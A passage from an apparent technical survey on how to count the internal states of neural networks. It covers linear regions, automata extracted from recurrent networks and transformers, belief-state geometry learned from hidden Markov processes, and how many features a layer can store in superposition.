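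They also computed an upper bound from the trained weights, using the fact that a neuron that never switches cannot divide a region. They tested both bounds on MNIST networks with 22 hidden neurons and 10 output neurons, which are small enough to count the regions exactly over all possible images, not just a slice of them. The lower bounds were of similar orders of magnitude to the exact counts and, for networks with many regions, took far less time to compute. The new upper bound was much tighter than the previous one when one hidden layer had a single neuron, but hardly any tighter when the two layers were of similar size. The method still has to solve, at each step, a problem that is NP-hard in general, and 32 neurons is very few by current standards.

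A simpler option is to run the network on many inputs and count the different patterns. For instance, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) maps regions on a two-dimensional grid of inputs. A grid can miss regions smaller than its spacing, so the count is a lower bound. Qi and colleagues cite work showing that uniform sampling becomes exponentially worse at finding small regions as the number of input dimensions grows.

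### Why the count does not carry over to language models

Most large language models have no linear regions to count. Their activation functions, such as SwiGLU, are smooth curves, so the local formula changes continuously with the input. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) creates regions by replacing each curve with a ReLU network that stays close to it on a chosen dataset. The number of regions then depends on how close the match has to be, because a closer match generally takes more straight pieces.

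Attention would be a problem even if every neuron were a ReLU, because softmax, the function that produces its proportions, is smooth too. Ma and Wolfinger prove that a ReLU transformer is piecewise linear if it reads only one token, since that token's proportion is then always 1. Their proof does not cover longer inputs, and their formula leaves out normalisation, which is not linear either.

Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, studied an idealised transformer in which each attention head picks the single best-matching token instead of blending several. They varied one token's vector while holding the context fixed. For long texts of N tokens, the maximum number of regions grows in proportion to N^(H × L), where H is the number of heads per layer and L is the number of layers, provided that H is smaller than the width. With eight heads and two layers, doubling the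 text's length multiplies the maximum by 2^16, or 65,536. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) also finds that the attainable number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Both results describe how many regions a transformer could have, not how many a trained model does have, and for ordinary ReLU networks the maximum turned out to be a very poor guide to the typical number. Both also let the input vectors vary continuously, whereas a language model receives only the vectors of the tokens in its vocabulary.

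*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes regions of a language model's activation space in which small changes to the activations barely affect the output, separated by boundaries where the output changes quickly. The study found them in relatively small models from the GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama families, though Gemma was an exception. These regions seem to be much larger than linear regions, but the evidence is indirect. The study did not estimate how many there are or whether the number grows with model size.

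## States that make a difference to behaviour

Linear regions group inputs by the formula a network applies to them. Another approach groups inputs by what the network does next. Computer scientists devised this approach for automata, where it gives an exact number of states. For a trained network, it gives a lower bound that anyone can check, but rarely an exact total.

### The rule for counting an automaton's states

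A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time. It has a fixed set of states, one of which is the starting state, and a rule that gives the next state for each pair of current state and symbol. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a string if it is in one of them after reading the last symbol. The set of strings it accepts is called its language.

Different automata can have the same language, because a designer can always add duplicate states. The Myhill-Nerode rule removes the duplicates. Call the symbols read so far a history. Two histories share a state if no continuation separates them, meaning that any string added to both gives the same result for both. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, writes the rule for a language L as

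w ≡ v if and only if, for every string z, wz is in L exactly when vz is in L

where w and v are the histories and z is the continuation. If the rule sorts all histories into a finite number of classes, the smallest automaton for L has one state per class, and it is unique apart from the names of the states. If the number of classes is infinite, no finite automaton has that language.

The language of all strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s has exactly two states. Histories with an even number of 1s share one state, because the full string is in the language exactly when the continuation also has an even number of 1s. Histories with an odd number of 1s share the other. The two states are different because, if nothing is added, an even history is in the language and an odd one is not.

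The next example is the language of strings whose number of 1s is divisible by three. The table shows whether each of three histories, followed by each of two continuations, gives a string in the language.

| History | Add nothing | Add 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| empty | yes | no |
| 1 | no | no |
| 11 | no | yes |

All three rows differ, so each pair of histories has a continuation that separates it, and the language has at least three states. It has exactly three because only the remainder after dividing the number of 1s by three (0, 1 or 2) affects what happens later.

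The same table can prove, with only four runs, that a trained network has more than two behavioural states. If the network outputs yes, no, no and yes on the empty string, 1, 11 and 111, it has at least three, whatever its size or design. A recurrent network with these outputs must also have three different hidden vectors after the empty string, 1 and 11, because identical vectors would lead to identical outputs from then on, given the same further input.

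Proving that the network has *exactly* three states is much harder. For the language, one line of arithmetic covers every string, but the network might miscount at the fortieth 1, and any such mistake separates histories that the language treats as the same. The proof must rule out every further distinction, over strings of every length.

### Grouping the hidden vectors

Researchers have extracted automata from recurrent networks since the 1990s, mostly by one procedure. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes it. Researchers run the network on many strings and collect the hidden vector after every symbol. They partition the vectors into groups and treat each group as a state. For each group and symbol, they draw an arrow to the group where the next vector most often falls. Finally, they minimise the automaton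 with a standard algorithm, which merges states that give the same results whatever symbols follow.

The simplest partition cuts every coordinate into equal intervals. With two intervals that meet at 0.5, the vector (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) goes into the cell labelled 1, 0, 0. As with configurations, the possibilities multiply, so cutting each of n coordinates into q intervals gives q^n cells. The networks in the 1996 paper that proposed this grid had 8 hidden values, which gives 2^8 = 256 cells with two intervals each. With 50 hidden values, there are 2^50 cells, or about 10^15, with two intervals each and about 7 × 10^23 with three.

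Clustering algorithms avoid this growth by grouping the vectors that occur, but the researcher usually has to choose the number of groups. Wang and colleagues found that the groups were poorly separated with fewer than six. If one group contains vectors from two real states, the same symbol can lead from it to different states, and the automaton will be wrong. Having too many groups does less harm, because minimisation can merge the surplus.

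An older objection is that no partition may be fine enough. In some networks, hidden vectors that start almost identical drift apart exponentially, so vectors in the same small cell could develop differently. Wang and colleagues tested this by starting their networks from random hidden vectors, and found that the choice of starting vector made little difference to the automata they extracted.

### Splitting states only on evidence

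Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, replaced the fixed partition with one that grows only when the network's outputs require it. They used L*, an algorithm from 1987 that builds the smallest automaton consistent with a table like the one above. L* needs a teacher that can determine whether a given string is in the language and supply a counterexample if a proposed automaton differs from the language. Weiss and colleagues used the trained network as the teacher.

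For the language of strings whose number of 1s is a multiple of three, L* starts with only the "add nothing" column. The histories 1 and 11 have the same entry in that column, so L* builds a two-state automaton that accepts only strings without 1s. The string 111 is a counterexample. L* then adds a column for the continuation 1, which separates 1 from 11, and the next automaton has three states.

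Finding out how the network classifies a single string takes only one run. Comparing an automaton with the network on every string is not feasible, so Weiss and colleagues compare it with a rough partition of the hidden vectors, which starts as a single cell. They trace strings through the automaton and the partition in parallel, looking for two histories that lead to the same cell but to different states of the automaton. The automaton accepts some continuation from one of those states and rejects it from the other, so they add that continuation to both histories and run the network on the resulting strings. If the automaton misclassifies either string, that string is a counterexample. If it classifies both correctly, the network treats the two histories differently, and they split the cell. The first split creates many cells at once to keep the process from stopping too early, and each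 later split adds one.

They tested the method on networks trained to recognise random languages whose smallest automata had five or ten states. In 36 of 54 runs, it recovered the automaton that had generated the training data. For GRUs, a common type of recurrent network, trained on the ten-state languages, eight of the nine extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and on average they agreed with their networks on more than 99 per cent of strings, even strings of 1,000 symbols. The ninth had 155 states. The method can also stop too soon. One run on an LSTM, another common type of recurrent network, produced a two-state automaton for a five-state language.

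No finite automaton can recognise a language of balanced brackets, which contains strings such as (()). After n opening brackets, exactly n closing brackets complete the string, so each depth of nesting needs a separate state. When applied to two networks trained on this language, L* produced a series of automata that were correct to increasing depths, up to eight levels. One of the last counterexamples for the GRU was an unbalanced string that the network accepted, even though it had classified all of its roughly 44,700 training strings correctly.

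### Whether tens of thousands of states belong to the network

Weiss and colleagues also ran the older grid method on their networks, with two intervals per coordinate and a limit of 1,000 seconds. It often returned automata with more than 60,000 states, and none of these runs finished. The table shows the results of a shorter comparison, in which they gave the grid method 50 seconds. It covers GRUs of three sizes, with three networks of each size, all trained on five-state languages with a three-letter alphabet.

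| Hidden size | States found with L* | States found with the grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 5, 5, 6 | 4,497, 4,558, 4,485 |
| 100 | 5, 5, 5 | 3,188, 3,184, 3,197 |
| 500 | 5, 5, 5 | 1,200, 1,221, 1,225 |

The largest networks have the fewest states in the last column. Weiss and colleagues explain that larger networks take longer to run, so the search visited fewer cells before time ran out. The language made little difference. For ten-state languages, the grid method found about 4,600, 3,200 and 1,200 states. These figures and the 60,000 mainly measure how far the search got. Weiss and colleagues suggest that the grid may have been so fine that each hidden vector got its own cell.

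A large state count from L*, by contrast, is a proven lower bound on the network's behavioural states, because the network's answers separate every pair of states counted. Weiss and colleagues trained a network on simple lists in JSON, a common data format. The language needs only six states, and the network was right on all 20,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings. After 400 seconds, L* had reached 441 states and was still finding mistakes, such as the unfinished list "[S," which the network accepted. For another network, trained on strings that contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, L* reached 118 states, although the language needs only seven.

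For some networks, the L* method itself produced automata with more than 30,000 states before the automaton and the partition agreed, so Weiss and colleagues set limits on time or size. This figure is harder to interpret because it could refer to either the automaton that L* proposed or the partition. All of the states are real distinctions if it refers to the automaton, but many may be duplicates if it refers to the partition, because two cells can lead to the same behaviour on every later input.

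A count of cells in the tens of thousands can therefore be correct but almost uninformative about behaviour. A ten-state automaton that agrees with a network on 99.9 per cent of strings also does not show that the network has only ten states, because each string on which they disagree is evidence of at least one more.

### Duplicate states and missing states

A network can represent one state of the smallest automaton in several ways. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, began with a tree that had a separate state for every history in a small set of strings. They merged two states if the network gave both the same answer and their hidden vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. They tested this method on the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small examples. The method always led to the smallest automaton for six of the languages,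 and did so in three runs out of five for the seventh.

The number of states before minimisation depended on how similar two vectors had to be for their states to be merged. For the language that repeats *ab*, a loose threshold merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string. A strict threshold gave a correct automaton with many redundant states, and minimisation reduced it to two states. The minimal number also depends on a convention. Merrill and Tsilivis give one state for the language of strings made up only of *a*s because they leave out the "dead" state, which is for strings that contain any other symbol. The Myhill-Nerode rule includes that state and gives two.

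They also found that the number of internal states can fall while behaviour stays the same. Their networks reached perfect accuracy on the test strings after one or two passes through the training data. With further training, the number of states before minimisation tended to keep falling for six of the seven languages, so training itself seems to have merged duplicate states.

Training can also make the states discrete, which removes the need for a threshold. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, added random noise to each neuron's total input during training. The neurons' outputs range from −1 to 1, and noise matters least near the ends, so the outputs of the active neurons moved there and became almost binary. On the third Tomita language, four of the 20 neurons were active and produced eight tight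 clusters out of a possible 2^4 = 16. Minimisation reduced the eight to the correct five. When Oliva and Lago-Fernández pushed a hidden vector out of its cluster, the network returned to the expected clusters within a few steps. It also made no errors on strings of a million symbols, although it had trained on strings of at most 100. These results are unusually good evidence that the method of analysis did not create the states.

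A network trained in the same way to add numbers in base 4 had 14 clusters. Only the carry, which is 0 or 1, affects later digits, so two states are enough to predict them. If the digit the network has just written also counts as part of the state, there are eight states.

Some networks appear to have fewer states than the language needs. In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained about 500 networks, each on a different formal language, and tried to decode the state of the language's smallest automaton from the network's hidden vector. Decoding accuracy was often not very high and fell as the automata got larger, but it improved when they merged a few of the automaton's states into "superstates". A network that merged two of the automaton's states would give wrong answers for some strings, so a network that gives no wrong answers must still distinguish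 them in some form that the decoder missed.

### Why no general test can confirm the count

Confirming an extracted automaton requires showing that it matches the network on every string. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that this problem is undecidable for recurrent language models with ReLU neurons and automata that assign each string a probability rather than a yes or no. No algorithm can therefore give the right answer in every case. The proof relies on unlimited precision, which lets the digits of a single activation store unlimited information. A network can then imitate any computer program, and no algorithm can predict what every program will do.

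Real networks use rounded numbers, so a recurrent network has a finite number of configurations and the question has an answer in principle, but finding it is still too hard in general. Marzouk and de la Higuera also proved that it is NP-hard to approximate the largest difference between the two sets of probabilities, even for strings of limited length, and the result extends to networks with finite precision. Like the results on counting linear regions, these theorems concern the worst case, and L* often does well on small networks. But Weiss and colleagues point out that agreement between L* and its partition does not guarantee that the network agrees with them.

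### Small transformers and known automata

The Myhill-Nerode rule uses only histories and responses, so it also applies to transformers, which have no single hidden vector that they carry from one symbol to the next. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied L* to transformers with one layer and a width of 16, and used the vector just before the output for the partition. On six small languages, they recovered exactly the intended machine from 17 of 18 transformers. They also trained transformers to tell an even number of 1s from an odd number, which takes only two states, but these transformers did well only on strings shorter than the 32 symbols they had trained on. When a transformer fails on longer strings, the method keeps finding new distinctions until its time runs out, and then returns a large automaton.

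Two theoretical results suggest why a two-state language can be harder for a transformer than one with more states. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers whose attention heads each attend to a single position can track the same states as "counter-free" automata, which cannot count in a repeating cycle. Both languages worked out by hand above need such a cycle. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) defines a transformer's states by the Myhill-Nerode rule and shows that, for the idealised transformers it studies, the states can be ordered so that the machine only moves forward. The states of an automaton that recognises even numbers of 1s can't be ordered this way, because it has to keep returning to an earlier state.

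In experiments reported in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025), transformers perfectly learned two languages whose automata only move forward, and their activations kept the states apart. On a third language, whose automaton can go back, the best accuracy was 98.3 per cent and the states were mixed together. The number of states a language needs is thus a poor guide to whether a transformer will learn it. (Adriaensen and Maene note that ordinary attention, which blends positions, can express the even-or-odd language, so their transformers failed to learn something that the design allows.)

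Transformers may also keep far more information than the task requires. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), a transformer read the beginnings of balanced bracket strings. Only the number of brackets still open affects how such a string can end, and the 35 valid beginnings of seven brackets have only four possible values for that number. The hidden vectors nevertheless identified the full sequence of brackets.

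### Counting states in a model that outputs probabilities

For a language model, the exact rule puts almost every text in its own state, because two different texts nearly always lead to slightly different probabilities for the next token. The researcher therefore has to decide which differences matter. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (Park and Choi, 2026) makes this choice part of its definition. The researcher selects a behaviour and a set of contexts, and two inputs are equivalent if that behaviour is the same in all of those contexts.

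Ignoring small differences in probability does not sort states into classes. If the tolerance is 0.01, a probability of 0.500 matches 0.508 and 0.508 matches 0.516, but 0.500 does not match 0.516. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, avoid this problem by turning probabilities into yes-or-no answers. In their main experiments, a continuation counts as accepted if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above 0.01.

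Researchers trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". The street map has 4,580 intersections. The valid remaining directions depend on both the current intersection and the destination, so an automaton that tracks them has 4,580² + 1 = 20,976,401 states, including one for the end of the route. The number is much smaller if only the next move matters. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) grouped about 4,500 of these intersections by their legal next moves and got 104 groups.

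Tests that check only the next move can miss most of the states. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

Vafa and colleagues ran two tests based on the Myhill-Nerode rule. The compression test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether the model correctly separates routes that lead to different states. Their best model, trained on random walks through a street map, almost always predicted a legal next turn. It scored at least 0.99 out of 1 on distinction but only 0.50 on compression. If the sampled routes are typical, the model has more behavioural states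 than the map, because it keeps the map's states apart and splits many of them. Models trained on shortest paths did badly on both tests, so they merged some states and split others.

Beckmann and colleagues examined the random-walk model's activations and reached a different conclusion about its map. On 146 pairs of routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination, the model failed the compression test for 94 pairs, but its activations showed the correct shared intersection for all 146. They traced the failures to long or unusual continuations, where overlapping features interfere with each other and the model no longer tracks its location correctly. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, while the activations still showed the right intersection in 99.8 per cent of cases.

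Under the strict rule, the extra behavioural states are real, because the model responds differently after the two routes, but they do not correspond to extra places on its internal map. Counting the intersections that the model represents gives about 4,500, while counting the differences in its responses gives a number that depends on how long the test continuations are. Training also affects the result. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a compression score of 0.71 on Manhattan taxi routes for a transformer trained to predict its own next internal vector as well as the next token.

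## States as beliefs about what produced the text

Even when a strict behavioural count puts nearly every text in its own state, those states can be arranged simply. If a process with a few hidden conditions produced the text, a good predictor only needs to track how likely each condition is. For an artificial process, researchers can calculate these likelihoods exactly and then look for them inside a network.

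### Hidden conditions and beliefs about them

A hidden Markov model is a process that produces tokens one at a time and is always in one of several hidden conditions. At each step it stays in its condition or moves to another and emits a token, with probabilities that depend only on its current condition. An observer who knows these probabilities can see the tokens but not the conditions. A *belief state* is the probability the observer assigns to each condition, given the tokens so far.

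Shai, Marzen and colleagues used a small example called Mess3 in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). It has three hidden conditions and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its condition with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05, and then emits a token. The most likely token is A in condition 1, B in condition 2 and C in condition 3. It has probability 0.85, and the other two have probability 0.075 each.

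When a token x arrives, the observer's new belief in condition j is

b′(j) = Σ_i b(i) × P(move from i to j and emit x) / P(x)

where b(i) is the old belief in condition i and P(x) is the total probability of x under the old belief. Dividing by P(x) makes the new beliefs add up to one.

At the start, all three conditions are equally likely. If the first token is A, the beliefs become 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075.

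| Condition | Belief after A | After a possible move | Times the probability of B | Belief after AB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.7725 | 0.0579 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.1138 | 0.0967 | 0.593 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.1138 | 0.0085 | 0.052 |

For condition 1, the third column is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.7725, and multiplying this by 0.075 gives 0.0579 in the fourth column. The fourth column adds up to 0.1632, which was the probability that B would come next. Dividing each entry in the fourth column by this total gives the last column. The text BA would swap the beliefs in conditions 1 and 2, so the beliefs depend on the order of the tokens as well as how often each one occurs.

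### Infinitely many beliefs in two dimensions

Longer texts keep leading to new belief states. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021) report in *Divergent Predictive States* that a hidden Markov model with finitely many conditions generally has infinitely many belief states, a result they trace to work by Blackwell in the 1950s. In one of their examples, a model with only two conditions has belief states that form a Cantor set, which is what remains of a line segment after removing the middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever.

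But all these beliefs fit into very few dimensions. The three probabilities in a Mess3 belief add up to one, so any two of them determine the third. Every belief state is therefore a point in a two-dimensional triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one condition. Mess3 has infinitely many belief states, and their points form a fractal, a pattern with similar detail at ever smaller scales. In general, beliefs about N conditions need at most N − 1 dimensions.

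A process with fewer belief states can need more dimensions. Shai and colleagues also studied a process that produces 0s and 1s in groups of three, where the first two digits are random and the third is 1 if they differ. It has five hidden conditions and only 36 belief states, but those states take up four dimensions.

### Finding the triangle in a transformer

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and a width of 64 to predict the next token of Mess3 texts. It could read texts of up to ten tokens, of which there are 88,572. For each text, they calculated the correct belief state and recorded the last token's vector in the final residual stream. They used linear regression to find the weighted sums of the vector's 64 numbers that came closest to the belief state's three probabilities. These sums reproduced the fractal triangle in considerable detail.

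With 64 numbers to combine, a regression might produce the expected picture by accident. To rule this out, the researchers fitted it on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest, and the error was about the same on both. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each text had the wrong one, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

In the process with 36 belief states, many beliefs give the same probabilities for the next token, but the transformer still represented them differently. Distances between beliefs accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in distances between the internal representations, while distances between next-token predictions accounted for only 31 per cent. Beliefs that give the same probabilities for the next token can give different ones for later tokens, so a network that merged them would eventually predict worse. The full arrangement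 of beliefs appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers, so counting states in the final layer alone would have missed some.

A successful regression shows that the beliefs can be read from the activations, but not how the network computes them. The update rule processes tokens in order, whereas attention processes them all at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* that attention in a one-layer transformer makes a separate correction for each earlier token and adds the corrections up, giving less weight to tokens further back. The resulting fractal differs from the correct belief geometry, and the MLP then turns it into something close to it.

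The match is never exact. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as the original experiment. The error in reading out the beliefs kept falling, roughly as a power law (each doubling of training cut it by a similar proportion). In a single run ten times longer still, the error eventually rose and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was settling on an arrangement near the ideal one, since a finite transformer cannot compute the exact beliefs.

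### Several hidden parts at once

Text usually depends on many things at once, such as its topic, its language and who is speaking. Suppose a process has N independent parts with three hidden conditions each, giving 3^N combinations. A network could use a joint representation, which keeps a probability for every combination and takes 3^N − 1 dimensions. It could also use a factored representation, which keeps a separate belief about each part and takes only 2N dimensions.

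| Parts | Combinations of conditions | Joint dimensions | Factored dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 243 | 242 | 10 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 59,048 | 20 |

The smaller, factored representation loses nothing as long as the beliefs about different parts are independent. For example, two parts might have two possible conditions each, with the first condition having probability 0.7 in one part and 0.6 in the other. Multiplying the probabilities for each part gives 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12 for the four combinations. But if the observer knows that both parts are in the same condition and considers either condition equally likely, two of the combinations have probability 0.5 and the other two have probability zero. Each condition of each part then has probability 0.5, as it would if the observer knew nothing, so the factored representation loses the link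 between the parts.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a transformer learns the joint or the factored representation. Their process had five parts, three versions of Mess3 and two "Bloch Walks", which are based on quantum mechanics and have no finite list of hidden conditions. The state of a Bloch Walk is a point in a disc, so it takes two dimensions, as a Mess3 state does. The predictions are therefore the same as for five three-condition parts, 242 dimensions for a joint representation and 10 for a factored one.

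At each step, each Mess3 part emitted one of three symbols and each Bloch Walk part emitted one of four. Each of the 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations of symbols had its own token, and a start-of-text marker brought the vocabulary to 433. The tokens did not reveal the five parts, so the network had to learn from the statistics of the sequences which tokens had a symbol in common. The main model had four layers and a width of 120, and it trained on sequences of eight tokens.

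Linear regression recovered the beliefs about all five parts. The researchers then counted how many dimensions were needed to account for 95 per cent of the variation in the activations. A factored representation should need 10 and a joint one 135. The number was about 100 before training, fell below 10 early in training and settled at 11.

A width of 120 is too small for a joint representation, so this model had to compress. Models with a width of 480 are more informative because they had more than enough room for all 242 dimensions and still learned the factored form.

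The five beliefs also occupied nearly separate directions. When the researchers varied one part at a time and held the others fixed, the dimensions used for the individual parts added up to 14, while all the parts together used 12. If the parts had shared many directions, the sum would have been much larger than the combined figure. The separation was already present in the token vectors, before any attention or MLP block. These vectors varied in about 12 dimensions, which matches the two required for each set of three symbols and the three required for each set of four.

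### When the parts are not independent

Shai and colleagues then linked the parts in a chain, so that the symbols some parts emitted changed the rules for later ones. The model still used about 10 dimensions. The theory predicts this because each token reveals the symbols of all five parts, so an observer can update their belief about each part separately.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced some of the tokens with random ones. A genuine token carries information about all five parts, while a random one carries none, and an observer cannot tell which kind a given token is. The observer's beliefs about the parts therefore become linked, and a factored representation makes worse predictions than a joint one.

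At every noise level, the models nevertheless went down to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When noise affected up to 5 per cent of tokens, they then stayed close to the factored form. With more noise, they gradually added dimensions and their predictions improved. Even when half the tokens were random, the final spread of the activations looked more like a factored representation than a joint one.

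Recurrent networks showed the same tendency more weakly. A network of width 32 needed about 10 dimensions for the five independent parts, and one of width 64 needed about 16.

The 2024 study suggested that, to reach the lowest possible prediction error, a network needs as many dimensions as the process has hidden conditions. It noted that natural language would require more dimensions than the residual stream has. The network would then have to compress its beliefs, and the study left open how. Factoring, as in these experiments, is one way to do this, and it loses no accuracy when the parts are independent.

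It also means that a network can represent many states in a few dimensions. Each new part multiplies the number of combined states but only adds to the number of dimensions. If each of the five parts had just 100 distinguishable beliefs, there would be 100^5, or ten billion, combined belief states, all within ten dimensions. Ten parts with three conditions each have 59,049 combinations of conditions, and a network can track its beliefs about them in 20 dimensions, so both numbers could correctly describe the same network.

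### Attempts on natural language

In all these experiments, the researchers built the process themselves and knew its hidden conditions. Nobody knows the hidden conditions that produce natural language. In principle, a hidden Markov model can describe any collection of texts, but it may need infinitely many conditions. Training text also comes from many unrelated sources, so a neural network has to infer which kind of source produced the text and what condition that source is in.

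One way around the missing list is to add a hidden condition to otherwise ordinary text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had the language model Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while a program pushed its activations in one of eight directions, which served as the hidden condition. The eight conditions formed a ring, and at each token the condition either stayed the same, with probability 0.95, or changed to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the documents alone.

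An ideal observer with full knowledge of the process could name the current condition 76.2 per cent of the time. A linear readout of the new transformer's activations was correct 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. The readout also accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in the ideal beliefs. Most of this did not depend on the ring, because a control model reached 41 per cent after training on text in which the condition could jump to any of the other seven. The ring did affect how the model arranged the conditions. The average activations for the eight conditions fitted a circle better in their true order than in any of the other 2,519 possible orders. This is good evidence that belief tracking can persist in realistic text, although the condition was still artificial.

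In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.2-1B, a model already trained on ordinary text. They gave it long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. The model inferred the curve's average and spread from the list, and its next-token probabilities came to match the curve. When the average jumped from 300 to 700, the model's predictions quickly moved to the new average but were too spread out for about 300 tokens.

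Both the average and the spread can vary continuously, so there is no finite list of conditions to count. The activations for different averages lay along a curve, and a linear readout trained to distinguish averages of 300 and 350 became less accurate on pairs of averages further along it. A single linear regression, which worked well for Mess3, could therefore describe beliefs like these poorly.

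In *Stories in Space* (2026), Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues had a language model read stories and rate, after each sentence, how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. They could predict the ratings from the model's activations, and changing the activations changed the ratings. The ratings followed smooth paths through a low-dimensional space. But the researchers chose the six emotions, and a rating of how sad a story seems is not a probability that some hidden condition produced the story. The experiment therefore shows that the model keeps an orderly record of a story's mood, but does not show that it has belief states in the strict sense.

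In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for hidden conditions without choosing them in advance. Levinson took 16,384 feature directions from one layer of Gemma-2-9B, grouped related ones, and looked for groups whose activity filled a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. This produced 13 candidates. A triangle can also appear by accident when separate features cover different situations, so Levinson tested whether a text's position within the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 passed at least one of two versions of this test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

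Only one of the five also had support from an experiment that changed the activations. Its corners seemed to correspond to text in the first, second and third person, but the second-person corner was hard to identify, and the changes had only a slightly larger effect than they did for the best random group. Levinson describes the results as preliminary. Even if all five are real, they come from one layer of one model, and without a list of the true conditions we can't tell how many the search missed.

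## How many features a layer could represent

Levinson's search started from 16,384 feature directions in a layer with 3,584 dimensions, which is possible because directions can overlap. Several theorems limit how many features a layer can represent, but the limits differ enormously because the theorems make different assumptions about the features and how they are read.

### Features as directions

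If a layer has m dimensions, its activation vector, written as a weighted sum of feature directions, is

h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_d w_d

where d is the number of features, f_i is the strength of feature i in the current input, and w_i is that feature's direction, a list of m numbers. For a French text about dogs, h would include the "French" direction and the "dogs" direction, each scaled by its strength. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that real networks represent features in roughly this way. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split it into two claims. One is that h is a sum of this kind. The other is that a weighted sum of h's entries is enough to recover each feature's strength. Neurons in the next layer start by computing weighted sums, so they could use such a feature at once.

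The simplest way to read feature i is to multiply each entry of h by the matching entry of w_i and add the results. If all directions have length one, this gives

f_i + Σ_{j≠i} f_j (w_i · w_j)

where w_i · w_j is the overlap between two directions. The overlap is 0 if they are at right angles, 1 if they are the same and −1 if they are opposite. The second term is called interference, the error that other active features add to the reading. Only m directions can all be at right angles in m dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable when features outnumber dimensions.

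*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) defines a set of features as being in superposition if every feature overlaps with at least one other and a single decoder can recover all of them to within a chosen tolerance. The paper measures recovery by R², the share of a feature's variance that the decoder accounts for. A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always outputs the feature's average scores 0.

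A neuron that responds to two unrelated things is not enough to show superposition. Shi and colleagues describe two features, each with its own neuron. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions remain at right angles and there are still only two features.

### Two features in one dimension

Suppose a layer consists of a single number, h, and has to store two features, f_1 and f_2. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. If their directions are +1 and −1, then h = f_1 − f_2. A decoder can estimate the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

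| f_1 | f_2 | h | Estimate of f_1 | Estimate of f_2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder is wrong only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². Shi and colleagues calculate that R² is 1 − p/(1 − p) for each feature. If each feature is active on 1 per cent of inputs, R² is 0.99.

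A linear decoder can only scale h and add a constant. Half the variance of h comes from the other feature, and scaling and shifting can't remove it, so R² is never above 0.5, however rare the features are. Researchers often test for a feature with a linear decoder, called a probe. Here a probe would score badly on both features, even though the layer stores them almost perfectly.

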